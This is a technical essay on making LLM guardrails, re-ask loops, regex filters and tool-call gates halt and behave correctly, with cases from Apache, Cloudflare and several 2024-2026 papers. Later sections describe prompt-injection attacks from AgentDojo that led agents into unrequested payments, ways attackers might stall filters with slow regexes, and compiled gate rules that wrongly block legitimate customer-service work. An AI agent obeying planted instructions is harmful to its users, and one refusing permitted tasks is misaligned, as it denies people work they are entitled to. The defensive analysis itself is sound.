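NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit has its own programming language for rails, called Colang. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the runtime that executes Colang handles a user's message as a series of events. It identifies the user's intent, chooses a next step and generates the reply, and it may call the language model one or more times at each stage. After every action or reply, the runtime looks for another step, and it stops when there is none. In the guide's example, one question about unemployment figures produces 14 events.

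Colang doesn't guarantee that a program will run out of steps. In version 2.0, the runtime appends new events to the list it is processing, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.colang.v2_x.runtime.runtime*, so the list can grow as fast as the runtime works through it. NVIDIA's *Flow control* describes loops, including one that begins with `while True` and ends only if a condition inside it triggers a `break`. Loops, arithmetic and comparisons are enough to simulate two counters, and therefore any computation, so halting is undecidable for Colang programs without a cap. Some loops are meant to run indefinitely, such as the one in NVIDIA's *Interaction Loop* that keeps a conversation going. In that case, only the work on each turn has to halt.

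Colang programs can also call Python functions supplied by the application, and a proof about the Colang file alone doesn't cover them. NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax* tells developers to inspect files from untrusted sources carefully before loading them, a task that no program can do completely. NVIDIA also lists the lack of a formal language description as a limitation of version 1.0. This is an obstacle to any proof, because a proof has to start from an exact definition of what each statement does.

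NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.colang.runtime* gives the runtime's limit as 500 events but doesn't explain what the user receives when the runtime reaches it, so a developer has to test this. The limit also counts events, not time, so it guarantees that the runtime halts only if every round of processing finishes. The runtime waits for each Python function to finish, and if one never does, the count stops rising and never reaches 500.

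Guardrails AI is a Python library that checks a model's answers with functions called validators. The developer chooses what happens when an answer fails a check. In an example from Guardrails AI, a validator rejects answers that contain words such as "damn". The library can then delete the word or "re-ask" the model, which means sending it the error message and requesting a new answer. The setting `num_reasks` limits the number of re-asks. According to Guardrails AI, re-asking happens only if the developer lets the library call the model and sets `num_reasks` above zero.

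Another option deletes the word first, validates the result and re-asks the model only if the result still fails. The second validation is useful because the deletion rule in the example makes only one pass, so it turns "dadamnmn" into "damn". Guardrails AI also records each failure in a history, which an application can check before showing an answer that failed on the last attempt.

AWS offers a loop with a stricter check. Its Automated Reasoning checks, described in *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, translate an answer into logic and compare it with a company's policy. Suppose an employee who has worked full-time for two years asks about parental leave, and the chatbot says they are eligible. The service extracts two premises (full-time work and 24 months of employment) and one claim (eligibility). If the claim contradicts the policy, the application can send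 the answer, the finding and the broken rules back to the model, ask for a rewrite and check again.

AWS recommends a hard limit, typically two to five rounds, "to prevent infinite loops". Once the limit is reached, the application should return either the best answer so far with a warning or a default message. The developer has to program this, since the service only reports problems and never blocks an answer.

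An answer that passes may still contain errors, because a result of "valid" covers only the claims that the service could translate into logic. If the developer forgets to mark the text that needs checking, some requests succeed with no check and no error message. The loop then halts at once with an unchecked answer. AWS advises developers to look at a usage figure in the response, which is zero if the check did not run.

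### Why only the counter ends a loop with a model in it

All the halting proofs so far use a quantity that cannot fall forever, such as the length of the text, its total weight or an entry in a list of numbers. A re-ask loop has no such quantity because the model replaces the whole answer, and the new one may be longer, break more rules or repeat the old one word for word.

The loop can also alternate between two mistakes. Suppose an answer must stay under 50 words and include a legal notice. The model might drop the notice to save words, then put it back and exceed the limit, then drop it again. The validators reject both versions but don't restrict what the model writes next, so analyzing the validators alone can't rule out this cycle.

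A probability estimate is weaker than a proof, and it cannot assume that the attempts are independent, because the same model answers the same question each time and may misunderstand it each time. If the attempts were independent and each passed with a probability of 80%, five would all fail only once in 3,125 cases. For some questions, no answer can pass. AWS's checks return the finding "impossible" when the premises contradict each other or the policy contains conflicting rules. AWS recommends asking the user for clarification in that case, since rewriting the answer would not remove the contradiction.

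A developer could try to restore a quantity that falls with each accepted rewrite by accepting only rewrites shorter than the previous answer. An answer of n characters then allows at most n accepted rewrites. But the model may keep producing rewrites that the program rejects, so the program has to count rejected attempts too. The number of attempts left is the only quantity certain to fall, because the program lowers it after every attempt, whatever the model writes.

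### An older case: Apache's mod_rewrite

Web servers have had loops and caps of this kind for much longer. The Apache web server's mod_rewrite module changes the address a browser requests before the server looks for the page. The site's administrator writes an ordered list of regular-expression rules. The server normally goes through the list once, but a rule with the flag `[N]`, for "next", sends it back to the top with the changed address. If every rule has this flag and there is no limit, the module works like an ordered rule list and can run any program.

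Apache gives the example of a rule that replaces one A with a B and restarts until no A is left, and urges "extreme caution" with the flag. Since version 2.4.8, the module returns an error after 10,000 rounds. An administrator can change this limit for a rule, for example with `[N=10]`.

Apache's `[L]` flag, for "last", resembles the marking of a final rule but may not end the rewriting. If the rules are in a single directory's configuration file, the server may process the changed address as a new request and run the same list again. In Apache's example, a rule sends every request to `index.php`. The rule needs a condition that excludes `index.php` itself, because otherwise its output matches its own pattern, as with `AI` → `an AI system`. The `[END]` flag stops the current run and also prevents these later ones.

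Apache 2.0.45 gave this outer loop its own cap, a default limit of ten internal redirects, according to Apache's notes on that version as quoted in SitePoint's *Looking To The Change Log…*. Apache's source code also contains a check for "deadlooping", which ignores a rewrite if the new address is the same as the one the list started from. This check doesn't catch a list that alternates between two addresses, or one that makes the address longer every time.

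In 2016, a bug report to Apache showed that a cap on rounds is not always enough. It describes a list with two rules:

1. Replace a capital X with a small x.
2. If the address still contains a capital X, start again from the top.

Each round of the two rules left one fewer capital X, but the server also appended part of the original address again in each round. If that part contained an X, the rules kept applying forever. A proof that the two rules halt on their own would have been correct, but it would not have ruled out this loop, because it would have left out what the server did to the text between rounds.

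The server also kept every intermediate text in memory until the request ended. If each round appends 24 characters, then after 32,000 rounds the growth alone takes up 24 × (1 + 2 + … + 31,999) characters, or about 12 gigabytes. The report gives 32,000 as the default limit, whereas the manual lists 10,000. Longer addresses could use hundreds of gigabytes. Anyone able to place such rules on a shared server could then crash it with a single harmless-looking request. Apache's developers fixed this in version 2.4.25 by making the server abort any request whose rewritten address exceeds twice the permitted length of a request line.

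### What comes out at the limit

Suppose a chatbot lists the phone numbers of 120 customers, and a filter replaces one number with a tag each round, up to a cap of 100 rounds. If the filter then returns the text, the reader sees 100 tags followed by 20 phone numbers. This partly masked text is especially risky because it looks as if the filter worked.

Releasing an answer that has failed its check can be reasonable if a warning helps the reader. Under AWS's first option, the employee might receive an answer about parental leave that still contradicts company policy, with a note that the system could not confirm it. The employee can then ask the personnel department. A warning would not help the customers whose phone numbers the chatbot has revealed.

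Blocking is the safest choice. Apache returns an error, and a chatbot can return a fixed refusal, such as "I cannot talk about proprietary technology" in NVIDIA's *Output Rails*. If the refusal is harmless, a filter that blocks at the cap lets no unfinished text through. But it is not permissive, since it withholds the customer list even though 20 more rounds would have made it acceptable. Users can also deliberately hit the cap by asking for very long lists, and an attacker who can influence what the model writes might use this to suppress other people's answers.

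The operator can add a final scan after the last round that searches the text for every left side in the rule list and blocks the text if it finds any. The output then never contains one of these banned strings, even if the rules would have run forever without the cap, so the operator needs no halting proof for this guarantee. NVIDIA's guide has a rail that could serve as this scan, a short Python function that looks for each word on a list and triggers the refusal if it finds one.

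### How high the limit has to be

No fixed number of rounds is enough for every text. A filter that makes one replacement per round needs n rounds to remove n copies of a banned string, so Apache's rule fails on an address with 10,001 A's. Replacing all matches in one scan helps with side-by-side copies, but not with nested ones. A filter that deletes "secret" still needs n scans if the text is "sec" repeated n times followed by "ret" repeated n times.

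One theoretical advantage of a fixed limit is that a program can check everything about the capped filter that it can check about single-pass rules, such as whether it can output a banned phrase. A finite-state transducer can carry out one round of an ordered rule list, because finding the highest matching rule and its leftmost match takes only finitely many states. Composing ten copies of this transducer gives another that carries out ten rounds. The drawback is again the number of states. If one round needs five states, 500 rounds may need 5^500 states, a number with 350 digits. The method also applies only to rules on text, not to loops that call a model or other programs.

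If the cap grows with the length of the text, these checks are no longer possible in general. A filter whose rules all shorten the text never needs more than one round per character, so the questions that were undecidable for such filters remain undecidable under a cap of that size. An operator therefore has to choose between a fixed cap, which some texts will exceed, and a growing cap, under which the filter's behaviour may be impossible to verify.

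Ideally, a cap is high enough that it provably never interrupts the filter. The binary counter stops within 2n + 5 steps on n digits, so a cap of 2n + 5 would never interrupt it. Proofs by weights or match bounds also give caps proportional to the length of the text. Other halting proofs give no usable cap. The rule `ab` → `bba` always halts, but a text of 41 characters can require a trillion steps, so any practical cap will interrupt some runs.

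### Checking a proposed limit

Ideally, a program could check whether any given filter stays within any proposed step limit on every text. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, established when this is possible for Turing machines with one tape. A program can verify every reasonable limit that grows more slowly than n log n, where n is the length of the input, but no program can verify a limit that grows at least as fast as n log n and always allows at least n + 1 steps.

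The boundary lies there because a one-tape machine that takes less than n log n time can recognize only what a finite-state machine can. Gajser proved that it runs in linear time and accepts a regular language. According to *Accepting-Path Counting at the One-Tape n log n Threshold* (2026), Gajser later proved that machines that can choose between several next moves also run in linear time if they take less than n log n time.

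For machines with several tapes, a program can verify a time limit only if the limit allows fewer than n + 1 steps for some input length n, which is too few to read the whole input and detect its end. Gajser also proved that no program can decide whether a given machine runs in polynomial time when the polynomial isn't specified, and the same holds for constant and exponential time.

The positive result for one tape does not apply to rewriting, because a rewriting step can do more than a machine's move. The head of a one-tape machine needs n moves to cross a text of n characters. A filter finds its next match anywhere in the text, and the search and replacement together count as one step. For example, the five rules that recognise powers of two take at most n steps for a task that no finite-state machine can do. A one-tape machine that repeatedly halves the number of `a`s has to cross the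 tape about log n times, which takes about n log n moves.

For rule lists, no general method can verify even a limit of n steps on texts of n characters. Suppose a filter's rules all shorten the text, and it can output `accept` from some permitted input exactly when a simulated program halts. Adding the rule `accept` → `accept` at the bottom of the list makes the filter loop forever on some permitted text if the program halts, but keeps it within the limit on every permitted text if the program doesn't. A tool that could verify the limit for every rule list and every set of permitted inputs would therefore solve the halting problem. An operator can still prove a limit for a particular list, for example by finding suitable weights.

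### The reply that outputs are finite

These results concern texts of unlimited length, but every deployed model has a maximum output length. That leaves finitely many texts, and a computer could in principle check them all.

This does not help if the filter can lengthen the text. For example, the rule `AI` → `an AI system`, applied repeatedly, lengthens the eight-character text "AI helps" forever. Because the rules can use the added space as memory, halting remains undecidable even for a single known text.

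If the operator also limits the length of the working text, as Apache now does, the objection succeeds. Every run either stops, exceeds the limit or returns to an earlier text, and a program can follow the run to find out which. The same search can compare every output with a specification, if a program can check whether each pair of input and output meets it. An exact guard for bounded outputs therefore exists in principle.

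The search is far too large to carry out. A 1,000-character answer is only about 150 to 200 English words, but with an alphabet of 128 (2⁷) symbols, there are 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length, a number with 2,108 digits.

A faster method than trying every text can work for particular filters, but probably not for all of them. Rules that never change the length of a text can simulate any program whose memory fits within that length. Deciding whether such a filter halts on a given text is therefore PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Those problems include all the NP-complete ones, and nobody knows a fast method even for those. A length limit lets a program decide whether a filter halts, which no program can do in general without the limit, but the computation may take unreasonably long.

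A limit on text length does not replace a limit on steps. A filter that counts upwards in binary on a text of 1,000 digits can run through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers without making the text longer. An operator who wants an answer within a second needs both limits, plus a time limit on each pattern match, because a single match can take too long.

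## The Cloudflare outage of July 2019: a filter that halts too late

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites. Its web application firewall compares each incoming request with a list of rules, many of them regular expressions, and can block requests that look like attacks. On 2 July 2019, one new rule used up the processing time of Cloudflare's servers worldwide. Each check against the rule was certain to end, but far too late for the visitor waiting for a page. Graham-Cumming (2019), who wrote the firewall's original code, describes the outage in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*.

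### Twenty-seven minutes

The rule was meant to detect cross-site scripting. Its pattern looked for something common in JavaScript code, such as a quotation mark, a digit or the word `true`, with an equals sign somewhere after it. The part that searched for the equals sign caused the trouble. Without its grouping brackets, it reads `.*.*=.*`, where `.*` matches any number of characters of any kind. One of the first two `.*` is redundant, because `.*.*` matches the same texts as `.*`.

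An automatic process deployed the rule at 13:42 UTC. The rule ran in "simulate" mode, which blocks nothing and only shows engineers what the rule would have blocked, but the servers still had to do the matching. Cloudflare normally tested new software on its own employees' traffic, then on a few non-paying customers. Firewall rules skipped these stages because new attacks call for a quick response, and a change usually reached all of Cloudflare's machines worldwide in under three seconds. This rule was not urgent, but the procedure still allowed a global release.

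Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages. The engineers first suspected an attack, but by 14:00 they had identified the firewall as the cause. They couldn't log in to their control panel because the login service, itself a Cloudflare product, had also failed. At 14:07 they switched the firewall off worldwide, and two minutes later traffic was back to normal.

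The rule had passed its tests, which sent a large collection of requests through the firewall to check that it blocked attacks and let harmless requests through. The tests did not check processing time, and the new rule didn't make them noticeably slower. A few weeks earlier, engineers had removed a safeguard against excessive processor use by mistake while rewriting the firewall to use less processor time.

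Cloudflare restored the safeguard, inspected all 3,868 rules by hand and began adding time measurements to the tests. It also planned to release rules in stages, except in emergencies, and to replace the program that did the matching.

### How backtracking multiplies the work

That program, called PCRE, uses backtracking. It tries one way of fitting the pattern to the text, and if that fails, it returns to its most recent choice and tries the next option. Each `.*` first takes as many characters as it can. For `.*.*=.*` and the text `x=x`, the engine makes six attempts to find the equals sign:

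| First `.*` takes | Second `.*` takes | Next character |
|---|---|---|
| `x=x` | nothing | end of text |
| `x=` | `x` | end of text |
| `x=` | nothing | `x` |
| `x` | `=x` | end of text |
| `x` | `=` | `x` |
| `x` | nothing | `=` (found) |

An attempt takes the engine several small steps. Graham-Cumming counted them for longer texts:

| Text | Attempts | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| `x=x` | 6 | 23 |
| `x=xx` | 10 | 33 |
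| `x=xxx` | 15 | 45 |
| `x=` and 20 `x`s | 253 | 555 |
| 20 `x`s, no equals sign | 1,771 | 4,067 |

With n `x`s after the equals sign, the step counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, so doubling a long text roughly quadruples the work. The last row is worse because the text contains no match. The engine tries every split starting from the first character, then every split starting from the second, and so on, so the number of attempts grows with the cube of the length. A text of 8,000 characters would need about 85 billion attempts, or 14 minutes at 100 million a second. Without the redundant `.*`, the same text would need about 32 million attempts. Cloudflare's full rule started only at quotation marks, digits and similar characters, so the work it did also depended on how many of these a request contained.

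This worst case occurs all the time in a filter, because most of the texts it checks contain nothing forbidden. Some remedies help only when there is a match. For example, if each `.*` takes as few characters as possible instead of as many, the engine matches `x=x` in 11 steps, and adding more `x`s at the end adds no steps. But Graham-Cumming found that this change saves no time if the pattern also requires a semicolon and the text has none, because the engine still has to try every possibility.

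Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *PUFFERDOS* that repeats side by side in a pattern make the matching time grow as a power of the text's length, while repeats inside other repeats can make it grow exponentially. The pattern `(a+)+`, for example, means one or more groups of one or more `a`s. Suppose the pattern must reach the end of the text, but an exclamation mark follows the `a`s. A row of 40 `a`s has 39 gaps, and each gap may or may not separate two groups, which gives 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, ways to divide the row. At 100 million a second, the engine needs about an hour and a half to try them all, and for 70 `a`s it needs about 187,000 years.

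*A Coq Mechanization of JavaScript Regular Expression Semantics* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof that JavaScript's backtracking algorithm always terminates, whatever the pattern and text, so even the search that takes 187,000 years eventually halts.

### Matching in a single reading

Ken Thompson published a faster method in 1968. It treats the pattern as a finite-state machine and tracks every state the machine could be in, so it never has to go back. For `.*.*=.*`, the machine can be in the first `.*`, in the second, or past the equals sign. At the start of `x=x`, the first two states are possible, and reading `x` changes nothing. Reading `=` adds the third, which means the pattern has matched. With at most three states to update per character, a text of 8,000 characters takes at most 24,000 updates.

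Google's engine RE2 works this way. According to *Efficient Matching of Some Fundamental Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (2025), its running time is at most proportional to the length of the text times the length of the pattern. To stay within this bound, RE2 leaves out back-references, as well as lookarounds, which are conditions on the text before or after a given point.

Back-references make matching hard for any regex engine, because they let patterns encode logical formulas. *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching, in Rocq* (2026) shows how. For each true-or-false variable in a formula, the pattern reads one `a` and either stores it, for "true", or doesn't, for "false". Back-references later in the pattern test whether the stored values satisfy the formula. The pattern matches exactly when some choice of values works, and deciding whether such a choice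 exists is NP-complete. Adding lookarounds makes matching PSPACE-hard.

Whether an operator gets the fast method depends on the programming language. *SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the standard engines of nine languages. Only Rust's and Go's were safe. Python's had no defence, and the other six had partial defences. Node.js, the usual way to run JavaScript on servers, and Microsoft's .NET each had a linear-time engine that developers had to switch on.

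Bhuiyan and colleagues also took 1,000 patterns that a detection tool had labelled slow and ran them on old and new versions of the engines. With the new engines switched on, none of the patterns took exponential time in JavaScript or C#, but some still did in Java and Ruby. Patterns that count repetitions can still slow down the fast method because they have many states.

### How common slow patterns are

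Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues checked 2,853 patterns from RegexLib, a public library from which programmers copy, and classed 440 (15%) as slow in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (2026). Older studies that they cite classed 1% of more than 400,000 patterns from Python software as slow, and found slow patterns on 339 of 2,846 popular websites. These shares are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what counts as slow. Bhuiyan and colleagues found thresholds ranging from 10,000 to 10 billion instructions.

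The detection tools also give conflicting results. Mahassadi and colleagues ran five of them on the library and on several hundred patterns from programs with known flaws. Together the tools flagged 1,411 patterns, but 1,051 of these were flagged by only one tool, and just five were flagged by all of them. Some of the 1,051 are probably false alarms. The tools also miss real cases, and only three of the five detected a typical slow pattern behind a 2018 security advisory. An operator therefore can't treat a clean result from one tool as proof that a pattern is fast.

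Automatic repair is no safer. A repair tool proposed changes for 401 of 537 slow patterns, and 364 of the changed patterns passed a second check. But many of the repairs limit how many times part of the pattern can repeat, for example to 500, so the pattern no longer matches everything it used to.

Cloudflare's outage happened without an attacker, and it is unclear how often attackers exploit slow patterns. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no publicly described attack. Mahassadi and colleagues compiled a list of exploited flaws, largely from security companies' data, and found 277 of 286 advisories from 2019 to 2023 on it. They found none of the 286 in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Xu and colleagues showed that attacks are feasible by finding 59 exploitable slow patterns in 12 popular projects. Developers had confirmed 21 of these patterns by the time the paper appeared.

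### Slow patterns around language models

Users can influence what an output filter reads, for instance by asking the model to repeat a text. An attacker could therefore trigger a slow pattern in the filter.

Red Hat's advisory *CVE-2026-15154 guardrails-detectors* (2026) describes a flaw in a guardrail service that checks text for a language-model application and lets the calling program supply its own regular expressions. The service passed these to Python's backtracking engine without a time limit, so one request could occupy a worker process indefinitely, and four could occupy all the workers in the standard setup. Depending on the configuration, the application then either stopped answering or let the model's text through unchecked. Red Hat rates the flaw as moderate because end users don't normally reach the service directly.

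A related flaw affected vLLM, a program that runs language models. NVD's *CVE-2025-48887 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to a nested pattern that vLLM used to recognise tool calls. OSV's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) classes the pattern's running time as exponential.

No comparable advisory is known for NVIDIA's guardrails toolkit or for Presidio, and Snyk's *presidio-analyzer* lists no known security issues for Presidio's analyzer. Presidio's developers still added a time limit for each pattern search in March 2026, described in *Add configurable timeouts to regex execution (default 60 seconds)* (2026). Sixty seconds is a long wait for a chatbot's user, and several slow patterns in a row could each take that long. An operator should also test what happens to the text when a search times out, since it may contain personal data that the search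 had not yet found.

Limiting the length of text a filter checks can cause it to miss attacks. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53539* (2025) reports that a single request of a few kilobytes could stall fastapi-guard, a filter for web requests, for hours. The developers made the filter faster by limiting how much text its patterns could match, but according to OSV's *FastAPI Guard has a regex bypass* (2025), it then failed to catch attacks longer than the limit.

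### Faults in the software that runs the rules

Slow patterns did not cause either of Cloudflare's two large outages in late 2025. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains one of them. The module that detects automated visitors accepted at most 200 features, which are the traits a learned model uses to judge a request. The list normally had about 60 entries, but a database change added duplicates that more than doubled it and pushed it over the limit. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers' rules against bots blocked many real people. The limit kept memory use bounded, but nobody had planned for a list that exceeded it.

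On 5 December, engineers used an emergency switch to turn off a rule that ran another list of rules. The software skipped the rule correctly, then looked for the results of the list it had not run, and failed. Cloudflare (2025) reports that this affected 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. The error had gone unnoticed for years, and the newer version, written in Rust, did not have it. A proof about the rules alone could not have revealed either fault.

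Both changes spread through the same system that had delivered the faulty rule in 2019. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare promised to release such configuration changes in stages as well.

### A time bound for the engine in use

An operator who proves that a filter halts should also prove how long it takes on the engine that will run it. For the rule `.*.*=.*`, the time bound is proportional to the length of the text on RE2 and to the cube of that length on a backtracking engine. A new engine can also change what a pattern matches. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a study of eight languages in which a quarter of the patterns differed in meaning or speed, so an operator who changes engines should also check the filter's behaviour again.

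If a filter applies its rules repeatedly, its total running time is the time per scan multiplied by the number of scans. A deletion filter may need n scans on a text of n characters, so if each scan takes cubic rather than linear time, the bound on the total rises from n² to n⁴.

Without such a bound, the operator can stop each match after a fixed time. Van Landuyt, a developer at GitLab, chose a limit of five milliseconds for patterns in a program that restricts how many requests a user may send. This is about 119 times as long as the slowest real match measured on inputs of up to 16 kilobytes. Previously a match could run for 40 seconds in GitLab's main application and without limit elsewhere, and after a timeout the program let the request through. According to a note in the code, developers should measure again if a rule ever needs nested repeats or back-references.

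## Tool-call gates whose rules only allow or block

A tool-call gate checks each action a model proposes, such as cancelling an order, before the tool runs. It uses verdict rules, which allow or block the action without changing any text. It is easy to prove that such a gate always reaches a decision, but harder to make sure that it enforces the right rules and still lets the model do its work.

### Why every decision ends, in any order

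A verdict rule has a condition, such as "the customer owns this order and the order is still pending", which is a finite expression combining lookups and comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". Because the condition contains no loops or recursion, the gate evaluates each part at most once. Checking a finite list of such rules therefore takes a limited number of steps, provided every lookup and comparison ends. No rule can trigger another, because none writes anything that another rule reads. The rewriting rule `AI` → `an AI system` loops only because its output becomes its next input.

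If a gate starts with the verdict "allow" and its rules can only change the verdict to "block", the order of the rules doesn't matter, because the gate blocks the action exactly when at least one rule fires. The order can matter if one rule can overrule another. For example, suppose the rules are "block payments over $100" and "allow payments to the landlord", and the last matching rule decides. A $500 rent payment is then allowed if the landlord rule comes last and blocked if it comes first.

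Cedar, an open-source language from AWS for access policies, has rules that permit and rules that forbid. It allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, and denies it otherwise (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). The order of the rules doesn't affect the result. In the paper's example, one rule lets every user of a to-do application create lists and another forbids interns to do so, so an intern's request is denied whichever rule comes first.

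### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar's designers kept the language small so that a program can answer questions about every possible request. Policies have no general loops, can't change data, and can multiply numbers only by constants. The documentation page *Security requirement* explains that Cedar also omits operators for formatting data and transforming strings and lists, partly because they disrupt automated reasoning. The application therefore has to put its data into a standard form before it consults Cedar. Otherwise a rule that forbids access to `bob@example.com` won't match `Bob@example.com`.

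The analyser translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. Users and resources can belong to groups, which can belong to larger groups, but no group may contain itself. Stating this requirement for all possible groups would make the solver's task undecidable. But a policy can refer to only finitely many groups, so the translation states the requirement for those alone, which keeps the task decidable and the answers exact.

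One such question is whether two sets of policies allow the same requests. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application where users can view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits this policy into three rules, which permit owners, permit image files and forbid access to private files. The analyser reports that the new version allows less than the old one. The forbid rule overrides the rule that permits owners, so they can no longer see their own private photos. The developer can fix this by attaching the exception for private files only to the rule that permits image files.

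The analyser can also find permits that have no effect and policy sets that deny every request of a certain kind. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) verified five such analyses in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The proofs cover the translation into formulas and back, but not the solver, which users have to trust. A tool built on these analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications, and the solver took less than 40 milliseconds per query.

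### From a written policy to rules

Most companies write their policies in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into rules. The Stack's *Cedar the access control building block that's perfectly timed for AI agents* recommends the policy language Cedar for agents. Researchers have begun to automate the translation. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, report that Mondl and colleagues use a language model to turn an agent's instructions into Cedar policies, which Cedar's analyser then checks for conflicts and for rules that have no effect.

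NOMOS is a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate without using a solver or a proof assistant. Each of its rules contains an identifier, a type, a list of tools, a condition and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks its tools while its condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks its tools until its condition holds. For example, NOMOS turns the airline policy's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a forbidden rule for the tool `update_reservation_flights` with the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy`.

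The compiler works in four passes:

1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses.
2. EXTRACT has a language model propose rules for each clause. The model must choose from a fixed list of conditions, which a person has prepared.
3. RESOLVE checks the proposed rules and repairs or rejects faulty ones.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the remaining rules and a report of all changes.

Only the second pass uses a language model. The compiler runs it five times and keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the runs.

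RESOLVE compares each rule with the list of available tools, the arguments they take and two tables about the conditions. One table lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other lists the arguments that each condition reads. Yu and colleagues tested the compiler on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and counted these defects:

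| Defect | Remedy | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools needed to satisfy it | Free those tools | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation for tools that only read data | Limit it to tools that change data | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't take | Remove the tool from the rule | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | Reject the rule | 5 | 0 |
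| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed | Reject the rule | 11 | 2 |
| All defects | | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The compiler repaired or rejected 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail candidates. It also checks for contradictions, such as two rules that together require an order to be both pending and delivered, and for references to tools that don't exist. It found no such references. After the vote and the removal of duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

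To see what the checks contribute, Yu and colleagues switched them all off and compiled a separate set of candidate rules. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work. A larger, commercial language model also produced rules with some of these defects, so a better model doesn't remove the need for checks.

### "Authenticate first"

The most damaging defect came from a sensible clause in the retail policy, which tells the agent to establish the customer's identity at the beginning of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. The rule therefore blocked both tools that the agent can use to authenticate customers, one of which looks them up by e-mail address and the other by name and postcode.

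| Attempted call | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order_details` | block | block |
| `find_user_id_by_email` | block | allow |
| `get_order_details` again | block | allow |

Under the original rule, the gate answers every call promptly, but no conversation can make progress. RESOLVE finds the two lookup tools in its table of tools that can satisfy the condition and removes them from the rule. The agent still has to authenticate the customer before doing anything else.

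RESOLVE checks for this kind of deadlock one rule at a time. If one rule blocks the login until the agent has looked up an order, and another blocks the lookup until the customer has logged in, each rule passes the check, but together they block both tools forever. Yu and colleagues wrote a pair of rules like this, and their gate loaded both without reporting a problem.

### Rules that work but are wrong

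A rule can pass every structural check and still do the opposite of what the policy requires. For example, one telecom policy required agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS compiled this into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time they are legitimate.

Yu and colleagues caught this by running the rule on recorded conversations of an agent without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had completed its task. NOMOS flags any rule-tool pair that would refuse at least 90% of such calls.

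This test can miss smaller errors. The policy allows basic economy passengers to upgrade their cabin, but the rule against changing their flights also blocks upgrades, because the same tool makes both changes. The rule refused at least four legitimate upgrades but stayed below the 90% threshold. The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

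### Fewer violations, and sometimes less work

Yu and colleagues used their hand-written rules to count violations among the calls that change data. With the gate, the share of these calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. About half of the remaining retail violations concern two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

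The improvement depends partly on how one reads the policy. The researchers required a separate confirmation for each change, but if one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates without the gate are only 36.8% and 13.6%, and the gate lowers them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

The gate did not clearly reduce the number of completed tasks. Success on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6% on the airline tasks and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% on the retail tasks, but neither change was statistically significant. The airline agent became more reliable across repeated attempts. It also made only a third as many changes to the data, and most of the eliminated changes had broken the policy.

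The cost was much higher on some tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote their own. These are the results for one agent model:

| Tasks | Successful attacks, without → with gate | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
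| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The main rule allows an action only if the user has named its target, such as the recipient of a message. This works fairly well for banking, where users usually say whom to pay or have paid the recipient before. In Slack, a workplace chat program, users often ask the agent to act on something it first has to find, such as an article a colleague posted. The rule can't distinguish a link the agent found for the user from one an attacker planted, so it blocks both.

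The zero for banking does not count some payments that the user had not asked for. In 8 of 288 attacked conversations, the agent responded to the planted instructions by paying someone in the account's transaction history. The policy allows such payments, and the attacker got nothing from them.

### What LEANGUARD proves

NOMOS checks whether the rules can work, while *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that a gate written in Lean, along with its policies, applies its rules correctly. The gate allows a call only if the call has at least one applicable permit, meets every applicable requirement, and matches no forbid. Conditions can also refer to earlier events, such as "the agent has already read this order". Evaluation still ends because each condition is evaluated over a finite record.

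Sankar and colleagues used temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, to define what these policies mean separately from the program that evaluates them. They then proved in Lean that the program and the definition agree for every policy and every history, so any call the gate allows satisfies the formal policy. Lean checks the proofs when somebody builds the policy, so the gate doesn't have to construct a proof for each call.

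The guarantee depends on several things outside the proof:

- The program that supplies the facts must report them correctly.
- Every call that matters must pass through the gate.
- The formal policy must express what the company wants. In the experiments, a language model drafted the policies and people corrected them.
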